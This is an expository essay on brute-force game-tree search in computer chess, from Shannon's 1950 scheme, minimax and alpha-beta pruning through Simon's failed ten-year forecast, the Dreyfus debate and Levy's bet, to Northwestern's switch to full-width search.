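# Brute-force search in chess and other games: why scaling it beat human champions without producing general intelligence

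## How a computer chooses a chess move by search

On 11 May 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It searched about 200 million chess positions a second, according to Hsu (1999), who designed its chips. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, and a faster computer of the same design would have chosen better moves without being able to do anything else.

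These programs use game-tree search. They try out moves, the replies to those moves and the replies to the replies, score the resulting positions, and work back from the scores to choose a move. The design is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Claude Shannon, then a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, described it in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Half a century later, Hsu still described both chess programs and chess machines as following Shannon's basic scheme.

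### The game tree and its size

A game tree has the current position at its root and one branch for every legal move. Each branch leads to a new position, which has a branch for every legal reply, and so on until the game is over. A ply is one move by one player, so a full chess move, one by White and one by Black, is two plies. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces the word to a 1959 machine learning paper by Arthur Samuel and guesses that it came from either "play" or the layers in plywood.

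In chess, both players can see the whole position and nothing is left to chance. Shannon, citing the game theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, notes that every position must therefore be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. Working backwards through the tree from the finished games proves this. A position is won for the side to move if at least one move leads to a win for that side, lost if every move leads to a loss, and drawn otherwise. With unlimited time, a computer could label the starting position this way and then play perfectly.

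The obstacle is the branching factor, the average number of moves available in a position, which is about 35 in chess. If every position offered exactly 35 moves, there would be 1,225 positions after two plies, about 1.5 million after four and 1.8 billion after six. Shannon used a slightly lower figure, 30, which gives roughly 1,000 continuations for each pair of moves, or 10^120 possible lines of play over a game of 40 pairs. A computer that checked one line every microsecond would need about 3 × 10^106 years to finish. (Shannon printed "over 10^90 years", which is far too low but doesn't affect his point.) He also considered a dictionary with the right move for every position, and estimated that it would need about 10^43 entries. That number is smaller because different orders of moves often lead to the same position, which later programs exploited. Even so, no one could compile such a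 dictionary either.

### Stopping early: the evaluation function and minimax

Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few plies and estimating the result with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching any further. His example gives the score in units of one pawn. For each item in the table, the program subtracts Black's number from White's and multiplies the difference by the weight, then adds up the results.

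| Item counted for each side | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawns | −0.5 |
| Legal moves available | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns lower their owner's score because they are hard to defend. The king gets the arbitrary value of 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon noted that a real program would need many more terms. Suppose White has won a knight for two pawns (3 − 2 = 1), has one more isolated pawn than Black (−0.5), and has eight more legal moves (+0.8). The formula gives +1.3, which means White is ahead by somewhat more than a pawn.

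The last two weights in the formula were Shannon's own rough guesses, and he thought that counterexamples could probably be found to any principle of chess play. A search to the end of the game returns an exact result, which is a win, a draw or a loss. A search that stops early and uses the formula returns a numerical estimate, which is only as good as the scores at the bottom of the tree.

The minimax rule carries those scores back to the root. It values a position on the assumption that each side picks its best move. When White is to move, a position's value is the highest among the positions one ply later; when Black is to move, it is the lowest. Shannon illustrated the rule with a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. White's moves came out at +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first. The nine scores in this table are invented, but they lead to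 the same three results.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | +5, −7, +8 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +2 | −6 |

Move B could lead to +8, the highest score in the table, but Black would answer it with the reply that leads to −7. The worst score that can follow move A is +1, so White chooses A.

Deeper searches repeat the same step at each level up to the current position, taking the maximum at White's turns and the minimum at Black's. Programmers usually simplify this by scoring each position from the viewpoint of the side to move. The program can then use the same rule for both players, reversing the sign of each successor's value and taking the largest result. For a position with b moves, this gives W = max(−W₁, −W₂, …, −W_b).

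### Every move or selected moves

Shannon used the name Type A for programs that examine every variation to a fixed depth and then apply minimax. He expected such a program to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side produce about 10^9 positions. Even at one position per microsecond, which he thought very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes for each move and ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. It would also stop searching after exactly three moves by each side, even in the middle of a check.

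Strong human players choose moves differently. Shannon drew on experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In one experiment, a master considered sixteen variations, from one to nine plies long, and looked at 44 positions in all.

Shannon's Type B program makes two improvements. It follows forcing lines until the position settles, and it screens out pointless moves. He proposed a second function, h(P, M), to rate whether move M in position P is worth examining. Checks, captures and attacks on valuable pieces would get high ratings. The rating required would rise with depth, so the program would consider fewer moves per position as it looked further ahead. Shannon recognized that some of the strongest moves look bad at first, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can capture it only with disastrous results.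 If the function rejects such a move, the program never examines it.

Selection looked far better on Shannon's 1950 figures because he was comparing Type B with plain minimax, which does a great deal of work that cannot affect its answer. The number of variations grows a thousandfold with every full move, so he wrote that even a little selection would help a great deal.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Suppose a program goes through the table above row by row, from left to right. It has to score all three replies to move A, and finds that A guarantees White +1. This guaranteed score is called alpha. The program then turns to move B. The first reply scores +5, but Black may have a better one. The second scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse. B is therefore worse than A whatever the third reply scores, and the program skips that reply. The first reply to move C scores −6, so the program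 skips the other two for the same reason.

The program has scored six of the nine positions and found the same move, with the same value, as full minimax. If the +8 in row B were +1,000 or −1,000, the result at the root would still be move A at +1. Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that provably cannot change the minimax result, whereas the screening in a Type B program skips moves that merely look unpromising.

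In deeper trees, a second bound, beta, serves the same purpose for Black. Beta is the score Black can already hold White to by playing differently earlier. If a position turns out to be worth at least that much to White, Black would have avoided it, so the program can stop examining it. Hsu explains both bounds with the example of a move that leaves the queen to be captured. One capture is enough to refute the move, so there is no need to examine the opponent's other replies, but confirming the refutation requires checking every answer to the capture.

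How much the method saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with the −7 reply when it examined B, it would have scored only five positions. If it had examined White's moves from worst to best, in the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine.

*The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* credits the first formulation to John McCarthy at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the summer meeting at which artificial intelligence got its name. The standard analysis came much later, from Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*. They considered a uniform tree, with exactly b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, and asked how few final positions a search must score if it always happens to try the best move first. The answer, which Marsland reproduces, is

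b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down.

To establish that a position is worth +1 to White, a search has to show that White can get at least +1 and that White can get no more. For the first part, it only needs to fix one good move at each of White's turns and check every reply by Black. Black moves ⌊d/2⌋ times in d plies, so this takes b^⌊d/2⌋ final positions. For the second part, it fixes one good reply at each of Black's turns and checks every move by White, which takes b^⌈d/2⌉ final positions. The formula subtracts 1 because both counts include the line in which both sides play their best. In the small example, b is 3 and d is 2, so the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

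In chess, with b = 35 and d = 12, plain minimax must score 35^12 positions, about 3.4 × 10^18, while ideal alpha-beta needs to score only about 3.7 × 10^9. At 200 million positions a second, minimax would take about 535 years. Alpha-beta would take about 18 seconds, well within the three minutes or so that a player has for a move in a serious game.

The gain from pruning also shows in the effective branching factor, the factor by which the number of positions searched grows with each extra ply. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025) defines it formally as the limit, as the tree's height h grows, of the h-th root of the number of final positions inspected. For plain minimax this is b itself. For ideal alpha-beta it is the square root of b, so in chess it falls from 35 to about 5.9, and the same computing power can search about twice as deep. The work grows unevenly from one ply to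 the next. In the ideal case, going from 11 to 12 plies roughly doubles it, while going from 12 to 13 multiplies it by 18. Every two extra plies multiply the work by 35, compared with 35 squared for plain minimax.

### How close real programs come to the ideal

A program can't identify the best move before searching, but it can make very good estimates. It can try captures first, because a capture often refutes a bad move. It can store a move that refuted one line and try it early in the next. Most importantly, it can use iterative deepening, which means searching to one ply, then two, then three, and using the best moves from each round to order the next. The repeated searches add little work because the early rounds are much smaller than the last. Marsland measured an average overhead of only 5 per cent, even without the benefit of the better ordering.

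Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well three tournament programs, one each for chess, draughts and Othello, ordered their moves. In positions where the search could stop early, they counted how often the first move tried was good enough to stop it. Higher up in the tree, the figure was above 90 to 95 per cent. Near the bottom, where most of the positions are, it dropped to about 90 per cent in chess and draughts and 75 per cent in Othello. They also collected earlier comparisons between the size of the trees that chess programs searched and the smallest tree that alpha-beta could have searched. Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, came within a factor of 2.2 of that minimum, and Hitech, from Carnegie Mellon University, within a factor of 1.5.

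The uniform tree is a simplification, because real positions differ in their number of moves and different orders of moves can lead to the same position. To avoid repeating work, programs keep a transposition table, a large store of positions they have already searched, and check it before searching a position again. Plaat and colleagues found that, for a chess program at nine plies, this cut even the minimal tree to a quarter of its size. A program can therefore search fewer positions than the theoretical best case for a uniform tree. They also warn that published efficiency figures look better than they should for searches to an odd number of plies, because the last layer then consists mostly of positions where every move has to be examined and good ordering cannot help. Even allowing for this, the square-root saving holds at least roughly in practice, and the 18 seconds above is the right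 order of magnitude for the regular part of a 12-ply search.

### Quiescence search

Stopping the search at a fixed depth can produce a misleading evaluation. If the last move searched is a queen taking a queen, a count of the pieces puts one side a queen ahead, although the other side will recapture at once. Shannon saw this problem in 1950 and concluded that his evaluation formula made sense only in quiet positions.

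Quiescence search is the usual remedy. At the depth limit the program keeps searching, but only through captures and sometimes checks, before it scores the position. At each step the side to move can capture again or accept the position as it stands, and the line ends when it accepts or has no captures left. Few moves qualify, so the extra tree is narrow. Hsu estimates that the program examines two to four times as many positions for the same nominal depth. He cites an early measurement that found the benefit equal to about four additional plies, which would otherwise have multiplied the number of positions by up to a thousand. Programs that use quiescence search commonly spend half their time or more on it.

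A program can still misjudge a position because of the horizon effect. If it is bound to lose its queen within its search depth, it may find a few pointless sacrifices that delay the loss until just after the search stops, so it scores the queen as safe. Marsland gives an example in which Black can block a bishop's attack on the queen with one pawn after another. After eight plies, Black has lost four pawns and the queen is still under attack, but the program scores it as safe.

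### Measuring playing strength

Whether a change to a program helps is a matter for the board, and chess has an unusually good instrument for settling it. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If D is a player's own rating minus the opponent's, then

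expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. Over 100 games, that is about 76 points to 24, from any mix of wins and draws. The expected score is 0.5 for equally rated players and about 0.91 for a player rated 400 points above an opponent.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a gap of 200 points means the same between two beginners as between two grandmasters, and the scale has no natural zero. For the same reason, ratings are meaningful only among players linked by a chain of games. If computers play only other computers, their ratings can drift away from those of human players, and a rating of 2,500 in one group may not mean the same strength as 2,500 in the other.

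### What counts as brute force

People have used "brute force" to mean several different things. Shannon applied it to his whole approach, including the selective improvements of Type B, because even with those improvements the program would rely on calculation where a master relies on familiar patterns. The history that credits McCarthy with alpha-beta uses it only for Type A. Marsland suggests using it only for programs with no selective part, which would exclude almost every strong chess program ever written.

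Brute-force search is more usefully defined as full-width search whose strength comes mainly from the number of positions it examines. Full-width search considers every legal move down to a set depth, except those that alpha-beta proves irrelevant. In principle, one could test whether a program's strength comes mainly from the number of positions by keeping its evaluation function the same, drastically cutting that number, and seeing whether most of the playing strength disappears.

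The purest case of brute-force search is solving a game to the end. A program that searches noughts and crosses from the empty grid to every finished game considers all moves, to a set depth equal to the length of the game. It chooses its moves by search alone, with no need to estimate the value of a position. But a program can also play perfectly without brute force. In Nim, players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move is in a losing position. Shannon mentions a machine built on this rule that played Nim without error. It owed its strength to the mathematical rule and only had to look one move ahead.

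Full-width search to a fixed depth, which Shannon called Type A, normally counts as brute force too. The exception is a very shallow search with a very good evaluation function. A program that looks one ply ahead and evaluates the resulting positions with expert knowledge considers every legal move, but any strength it has comes from that knowledge.

Full-width search with extensions, meaning extra depth for chosen lines such as sequences of forced moves, is harder to classify. By Hsu's account, Deep Blue in 1997 searched about 12 plies in general and up to about 40 along forcing lines. Marsland's wording would exclude such a program because it is partly selective, but the definition given here does not, since extensions add positions beyond the set depth and remove none within it. The same applies to quiescence search. Forward pruning, the Type B practice of dropping legal moves because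 they look unpromising, would put a program outside the definition. The second condition still applies, and how much of a machine's strength came from the number of positions it searched and how much from the chess knowledge in its evaluation function has to be established for each machine.

Brute-force search is wasteful because it examines every move, including outrageously bad ones, most of which no human player would consider. As a result, Hsu reports, one side is ahead by more than a pawn in 60 to 90 per cent of the positions in a typical 12-ply search. The computer scores these positions quickly, and because it searches every move, it misses nothing within its depth.

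The search process explains how a program plays chess, but little about what else it can do. A narrow system performs well only on the task, or small family of tasks, it was built for. General capability is competence across many unlike tasks, including new ones, without rebuilding the system for each. A narrow scaling success occurs when more computing power raises a method to or past human level on one task without improving performance on others.

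## The 1958 prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years

On 14 November 1957, seven years after Shannon's article, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was speaking in Pittsburgh at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, studied how people make decisions in organizations. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, who worked in Pittsburgh for the RAND Corporation, and *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) describes the content as their joint product. The forecast is dated to either 1957 or 1958 because the journal *Operations Research* published the text early the next year.

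### Four predictions and a wider claim

Simon gave each of his predictions a limit of ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, later quoted all four in full:

1. A digital computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer will discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics.
3. A digital computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
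4. Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about what computer programs are like.

The proviso in the first prediction covers only a machine that is strong enough to win the title but that the chess authorities refuse to admit.

In the same speech Simon made a much larger claim. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that their abilities would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the problems they could handle were "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Unlike the chess prediction, which could be checked in November 1967, this claim had no deadline.

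### The argument for ten years

Simon's audience used mathematics to schedule factories and manage supplies. He and Newell called such problems well-structured, meaning that people can state them explicitly in numbers and a computer can solve them by known methods in a reasonable time. They said that most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. In the speech, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, they gave three reasons a problem may be ill-structured. Its variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a policy on sick leave. Its goal may be vague, as in judging the quality of an educational system. Or there may be no practical algorithm for solving it.

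Chess has only the last of these difficulties, because of the size of its game tree. The position, the legal moves and the object of the game are all exact. A champion chess program would therefore have been good evidence that computers could handle problems that have no practical algorithm, but weak evidence that they could handle problems with vague goals.

Simon and Newell proposed heuristics for problems of this sort. They used the word "algorithm" for a systematic procedure that is sure to reach the answer. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is usually faster but sometimes fails. They said that they now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, "as contrasted with algorithmic", and that it both explained how people solve problems and showed programmers how to make computers solve them the same way.

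Simon then based his predictions on "these developments, and the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Set out as an argument, the reasoning is short:

- Heuristic programs already exist that solve some ill-structured problems, and some programs can learn.
- Research on such programs is moving fast.
- Ten years will therefore be enough to produce a world chess champion.

The first premise was true of a handful of programs, and Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". The second was an impression, and the extracts contain no measure of how quickly programs were improving at chess or anything else. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the gap between existing programs and the champion was small enough to close in ten years at the pace of the time, and if programs of the same kind could close it. Simon stated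 neither condition. Nobody in 1957 could measure the gap, because no program had played the tournament games needed for a rating.

Newell had been more careful in 1955, when he published a design for a chess machine and wrote that its mechanisms were "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work". Dreyfus later quoted this remark.

Simon and Newell made the forecast by extrapolating from what heuristic programs could already do to what better ones would do, not by counting on faster computers. Simon said that intuition, insight and learning were within reach of "any large high-speed computer", which implies that the machines of 1957 were adequate and that the missing part was the programs. Later forecasts based on the growth in computing speed rest on different evidence. In 1958, in a passage that Dreyfus reproduces, Simon, Newell and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote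 that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". They were writing about theorems and music, and they based the claim on their experience with logic and chess.

### The programs behind the forecast

Their best evidence came from logic, although they had started with chess. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) recalls that Newell moved to Pittsburgh in 1955 to program a chess machine, with Shaw collaborating from RAND. They soon switched to geometry and then to logic, for what Simon calls technical and accidental reasons. The resulting program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs in the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They got it working in a hand simulation on 15 December 1955 and as a running program in the summer of 1956.

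The Logic Theorist started from the theorem it had to prove and worked backwards towards the axioms, using rules of thumb to guide its choice of steps. Simon describes this as selective search. He and Newell were therefore contrasting a search that tries everything with one that tries only what looks promising, and they favoured the second, which Shannon called Type B.

By Dreyfus's account, the program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Dreyfus also reported that a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes without heuristics. Wang's success did not carry over to chess, where nobody had a systematic method that was fast enough. But it was awkward for the theory, because in theorem proving, a field the forecasters had chosen themselves,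 a program that made no attempt to reason like a person had beaten one that did.

The speech also mentioned a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to tell the letter A from O, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina, one that designed small electric motors, and one that played "a pretty fair game" of draughts. Simon claimed little about chess, saying that several computers knew the rudiments.

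Newell, Shaw and Simon (1988) describe two chess programs of the 1950s in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, a reprint of their 1958 article. One, written in 1956 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, played on a reduced board of six squares by six. It looked two moves ahead for each side, scored the resulting positions by material and mobility, and chose its move by minimax, almost exactly as in Shannon's Type A. It beat a weak player, and the three men concluded that machine chess had "entered the arena of human play". The other, written by Alex Bernstein for the IBM 704, used the full board and kept the search small by dropping moves that looked unpromising. By 1957 it had played what they called two "passable amateur games".

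Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program, usually called NSS after their initials, came a year after the forecast. It borrowed ideas from Newell's 1955 design, which nobody had turned into a working program. NSS worked from a list of goals, such as keeping the king safe, holding the balance of material, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves that served it, so the program never considered a legal move that served none of them. It then checked the proposed moves against the goals by looking at the likely replies. It could also stop at a move that was good enough instead of looking for the best one. Simon had argued that people in organizations decide in much the same way.

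One part of the design, its approximation to alpha-beta, survived into later machines. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* reproduces a passage in which John McCarthy lists Newell and Simon, along with Arthur Samuel and himself, among the early users of such approximations.

NSS played badly. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon reported that it was not yet fully debugged and that they could say little about its behaviour, though they thought it good in the opening. Dreyfus found only a few recorded games, in which it played "poor but legal chess". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon later judged that the Los Alamos program, Bernstein's program and their own all played at about the same mediocre level and used about the same computing time. The comparison is rough because the Los Alamos program used a smaller board, but it gave them no reason to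 think that goals and rules of thumb had put their program ahead.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the forecast in a 1958 letter to the journal. *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opens with mock advice to aspiring prophets never to make a negative prediction. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his complaint as a charge that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each point. Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later became a computer scientist, remembered laughing at the forecast. He had read about the RAND chess program and saw nothing in it resembling the play that even a master needs, let alone a champion. His chess judgment was sound, but his memory is unreliable on the details, since he puts the speech in 1956, before there was any such program to read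 about.

### Dreyfus and the deadline

Dreyfus made the most famous attack two years before the deadline. He had spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, studying philosophical questions about thinking machines. According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon criticized his report vigorously, and RAND released it over their objections.

Dreyfus thought that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all had an early success, predicted much more, and then run into difficulties they had not foreseen. Chess was his leading example. In the nine years since the Los Alamos program, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that computers now played poorly on a full board instead of a small one. No program could "play even amateur chess", though the predicted world championship was "only two years away".

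His explanation was that a computer plays by what he called "counting out", going through moves and replies one at a time. The chess tree is too large to search completely this way, so the program needs rules for deciding which moves to discard. He argued that expert players instead notice the promising part of the board before they calculate anything, using a skill that a programmer could not write down as rules.

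People have credited Dreyfus with saying much more than this. In *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams (2025) checked these claims against the texts. Press reports turned his account of one game in 1960 into a claim that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that Dreyfus had declared good computer chess impossible. Dreyfus denied it on live television in 1997, the day after Deep Blue's victory, and said he had always regarded chess as a formal game that a computer could in principle play at championship level.

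Martin and Williams find the denial largely fair but incomplete. Dreyfus did write in 1965 that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But he also listed chess in a table under "uncomputable games", on the grounds that nobody could search the whole tree in practice. As they reconstruct his reasoning, a computer could master chess by searching the whole tree, by finding a mathematical shortcut like the one for Nim, or by using rules of thumb to prune the tree as an expert would. The first was hopeless, no one had found the second, and he thought the third would fail because experts' knowledge does not take the form of rules.

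The list leaves out Shannon's Type A program, which needs neither a complete tree nor an expert's ability to spot promising moves. Dreyfus's argument was reasonable against the method that Simon and Newell expected to succeed, but much weaker against computer chess in general.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and artificial intelligence researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came close to this point in a furious reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complained that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that a problem was unsolvable, and that he ignored the size of computers. Even if the tasks attempted so far had been too much for the available machines, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert did not estimate how much that capacity would improve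 computer chess, but it was the right question, and Simon had not raised it in his speech either.

Papert also defended Simon's honesty against Dreyfus, who had accused Simon of hiding the failures of NSS by writing a 1962 article that made the championship seem close. According to Papert, the article described experiments in which people, not computers, followed rules to find checkmating combinations. The frank description of all three programs as mediocre appeared just four months later. Papert is more convincing on this charge, since Dreyfus himself quoted that description.

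While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program at MIT, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack VI. It beat him soundly in 1967. A newsletter for artificial intelligence researchers printed the game above Dreyfus's own sentence about programs that could not play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. The game is weak evidence of the program's strength because, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes, Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur.

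In 1967 Mac Hack also played in a human tournament, which gives better evidence of how strong the best programs were at the end of the ten years. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, shows students gathered around the computer at MIT while it plays an opponent miles away in downtown Boston. Papert, who had every reason to praise the program, claimed that it played "creditably good tournament chess" but conceded that it had not won the world championship. In ten years, programs had gone from beating a beginner on a small board to holding their own among ordinary tournament players, but they were still nowhere near the champion's level. The proviso about rules barring computers did not come into play, because no rule was needed to keep a computer from winning the title.

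The prediction about mathematics had fared no better. The best-known evidence for it was a supposedly new computer proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around the year 300. Papert replied that researchers had produced it in 1956 by working through rules by hand, before anyone had written the program, and that nobody had called it an important theorem. He did not name another theorem that would meet the prediction. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge, because neither field has anything as definite as a match result.

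### Levy's bet

In August 1968, nine months after the deadline, another ten-year forecast led to a wager. David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at an artificial intelligence conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) records that Levy offered to bet £500, then about $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half the bet. Others joined later, and the total rose to £1,250.

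According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the bet was that no program would beat Levy in a match within ten years. This was an easier target than Simon's because Levy, though a strong player, was weaker than many others. McCarthy also had the results of the first decade to go on when he again chose ten years.

For most of the decade Levy had no one to play. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough to make a match worthwhile. What changed his mind was the success of Chess 4.5, from a series of programs developed at Northwestern University. He played a later version, Chess 4.7, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, where it ran on a CDC Cyber 176, one of the most powerful computers of the day. (A caption in the museum's photograph collection calls the program Chess 4.6, but the record of the games agrees with 4.7.)

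The match began on 26 August 1978. Levy drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a final score of 3½ to 1½. He had won his bet, but the program had beaten an International Master in one game. Levy took 70 per cent of the points, which is the expected score under the Elo formula against an opponent rated about 150 points lower. Five games are far too few to measure the difference precisely. Still, a gap of about that size is much smaller than the gap between Mac Hack and a player like Levy ten years before, and programmers had closed most of that earlier gap by turning to full-width search.

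### Simon's verdict

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, about 39 and a half years after the speech in which Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. George Baylor, who worked on chess programs as Simon's student, wrote that Simon "was stuck with his prediction" and that "it took 40". Deep Blue won a match but not the world title, so even this result fell slightly short of the prediction.

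Simon defended the prediction sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory, in an email exchange with William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Rapaport had asked only where the prediction had appeared. Simon told him, advised him to read the whole article, and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, "and for the same reasons".

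It is hard to agree with him about the chess prediction as he made it, because a computer did not beat the champion until 29 and a half years after his deadline, nearly three times the period he had allowed. He can fairly claim to have been right that it would happen one day, at a time when a player as knowledgeable as Berliner found the idea laughable. But all four predictions in the speech included the words "within ten years", and without that limit the chess forecast would be compatible with a computer champion in 1967, 1997 or 2057.

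In later years, Simon also told Berliner that science needs such predictions because they galvanize a field towards important goals, and he would cite Leonardo's drawings of flying machines. That may justify making a bold forecast, but it has no bearing on the forecast's accuracy. Berliner's own career only weakly supports the claim that such predictions galvanize a field. He went to Simon's university to work on computer chess, but he said that Greenblatt's program had encouraged him to start.

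The most doubtful part of the letter is Simon's claim that he would make the predictions again for the same reasons. In 1957 his reasons were that heuristic programs had begun to solve problems as people do and that research on them was moving quickly. Deep Blue won far more through fast search than through human-like problem solving, so the part of the forecast that came true did so mostly by a method Simon had not proposed. Berliner recalled that Simon still cheered for the computers, including Deep Blue, although it did not play "in the style of Cognitive Psychology".

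## From human-like selection to searching every move

Mac Hack VI, which beat Dreyfus in 1967, was a Type B program. Like the program of Newell, Shaw and Simon, it examined only the moves that looked promising. In 1973, the most successful chess programmers in the United States began to search every move instead, and their main rivals did the same.

### How a plausible-move generator works

Richard Greenblatt started writing Mac Hack at MIT after a visit to Stanford in 1965. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalls finding printouts there from a match between a Soviet program and one by Alan Kotok, a former MIT student. Kotok's program examined the four most promising moves at each of the first two plies, three at each of the next two, two at each of the next two, and one at each of the last two. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 576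 lines, each eight plies long.

Greenblatt, a much better player than Kotok, was horrified by the analysis. A quick ranking of moves contains many errors, and a search can correct them only by comparing the results of several moves. With a width of one, the program follows the ranking, which Greenblatt called "almost pure noise". He later told Kotok that searching seven moves at each of two plies would have worked better than Kotok's eight narrow plies.

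Mac Hack had a more careful plausible-move generator, which ranks the legal moves and decides which to search. It kept running counts of the squares each side attacked and a record of pinned pieces, and after each move it updated only what had changed. It also estimated which side would come out ahead if both kept capturing on the same square. In tournament games the program searched the best 15 moves at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth, and added captures to the list. *MacHack Attack* gives the resulting tree as 127,575 moves, the product of the five widths. A tree with all 35 moves at every ply would have about 52.5 million.

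The risk is that the generator leaves out a move that matters. Suppose White's queen can take an undefended pawn deep in Black's position. Black has 35 legal replies, and the only good one is to push another pawn one square. This move doesn't capture or attack anything, but it closes the queen's only way out, and on the next turn Black attacks the queen with a rook and wins it. The generator ranks the pawn move twentieth and keeps only the top fifteen. In all fifteen lines the queen escapes, so the program values the capture at +1. Its true value is −8, because White loses a queen for a pawn. Searching deeper would not help, because the refutation would still be missing from the tree.

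Selective programs were generally weak at finding quiet defensive moves of this kind. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, report that forward pruning often fails in positions that call for good defence, because programmers find it hard to define what makes a defensive move useful. Errors also accumulate with depth, so a generator that keeps the right move 95 per cent of the time at each ply will keep a whole line of five right moves only 77 per cent of the time.

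Even so, Mac Hack was the best chess program of its day. Greenblatt recalled that it drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, for a performance rating (the rating that would fit a player's results in a single event) of about 1,200. Its best performance rating in later events was about 1,820, and it once drew with a player rated 1,880.

### The Northwestern rewrite

The next program to lead the field was Chess, from Northwestern University. Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, both engineering students, began it in 1968, and David Slate, a physics graduate student, joined them a year later. Versions up to 3.6 used a plausible-move generator and won the first three American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972.

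Slate and Atkin were nevertheless unhappy with Chess 3.6. *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988), a chapter first published in 1977, explains why the program took the form it did, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* reproduces their account of the rewrite. They compared Chess 3.6 to a dinosaur and expected its "gross weakness" to show soon in a series of ridiculous blunders. It had beaten the other programs because they were no better. Slate and Atkin put its strength at "low class C", a little above 1,400 on the American rating scale.

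Slate and Atkin made the change partly for reliability. Chess 3.6 used the same primitive evaluation function to score final positions and to choose which moves to search, so one misjudgement could affect both. If the function undervalued a move, the program never searched it and so could not correct the mistake. Slate and Atkin wrote that over the years they had developed "profound dissatisfactions" with the generator that chose the moves, although it differed little from those in other programs. They dropped it in 1973 after a suggestion from Peter Frey, who later wrote another chess program with Atkin, and began searching every move, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

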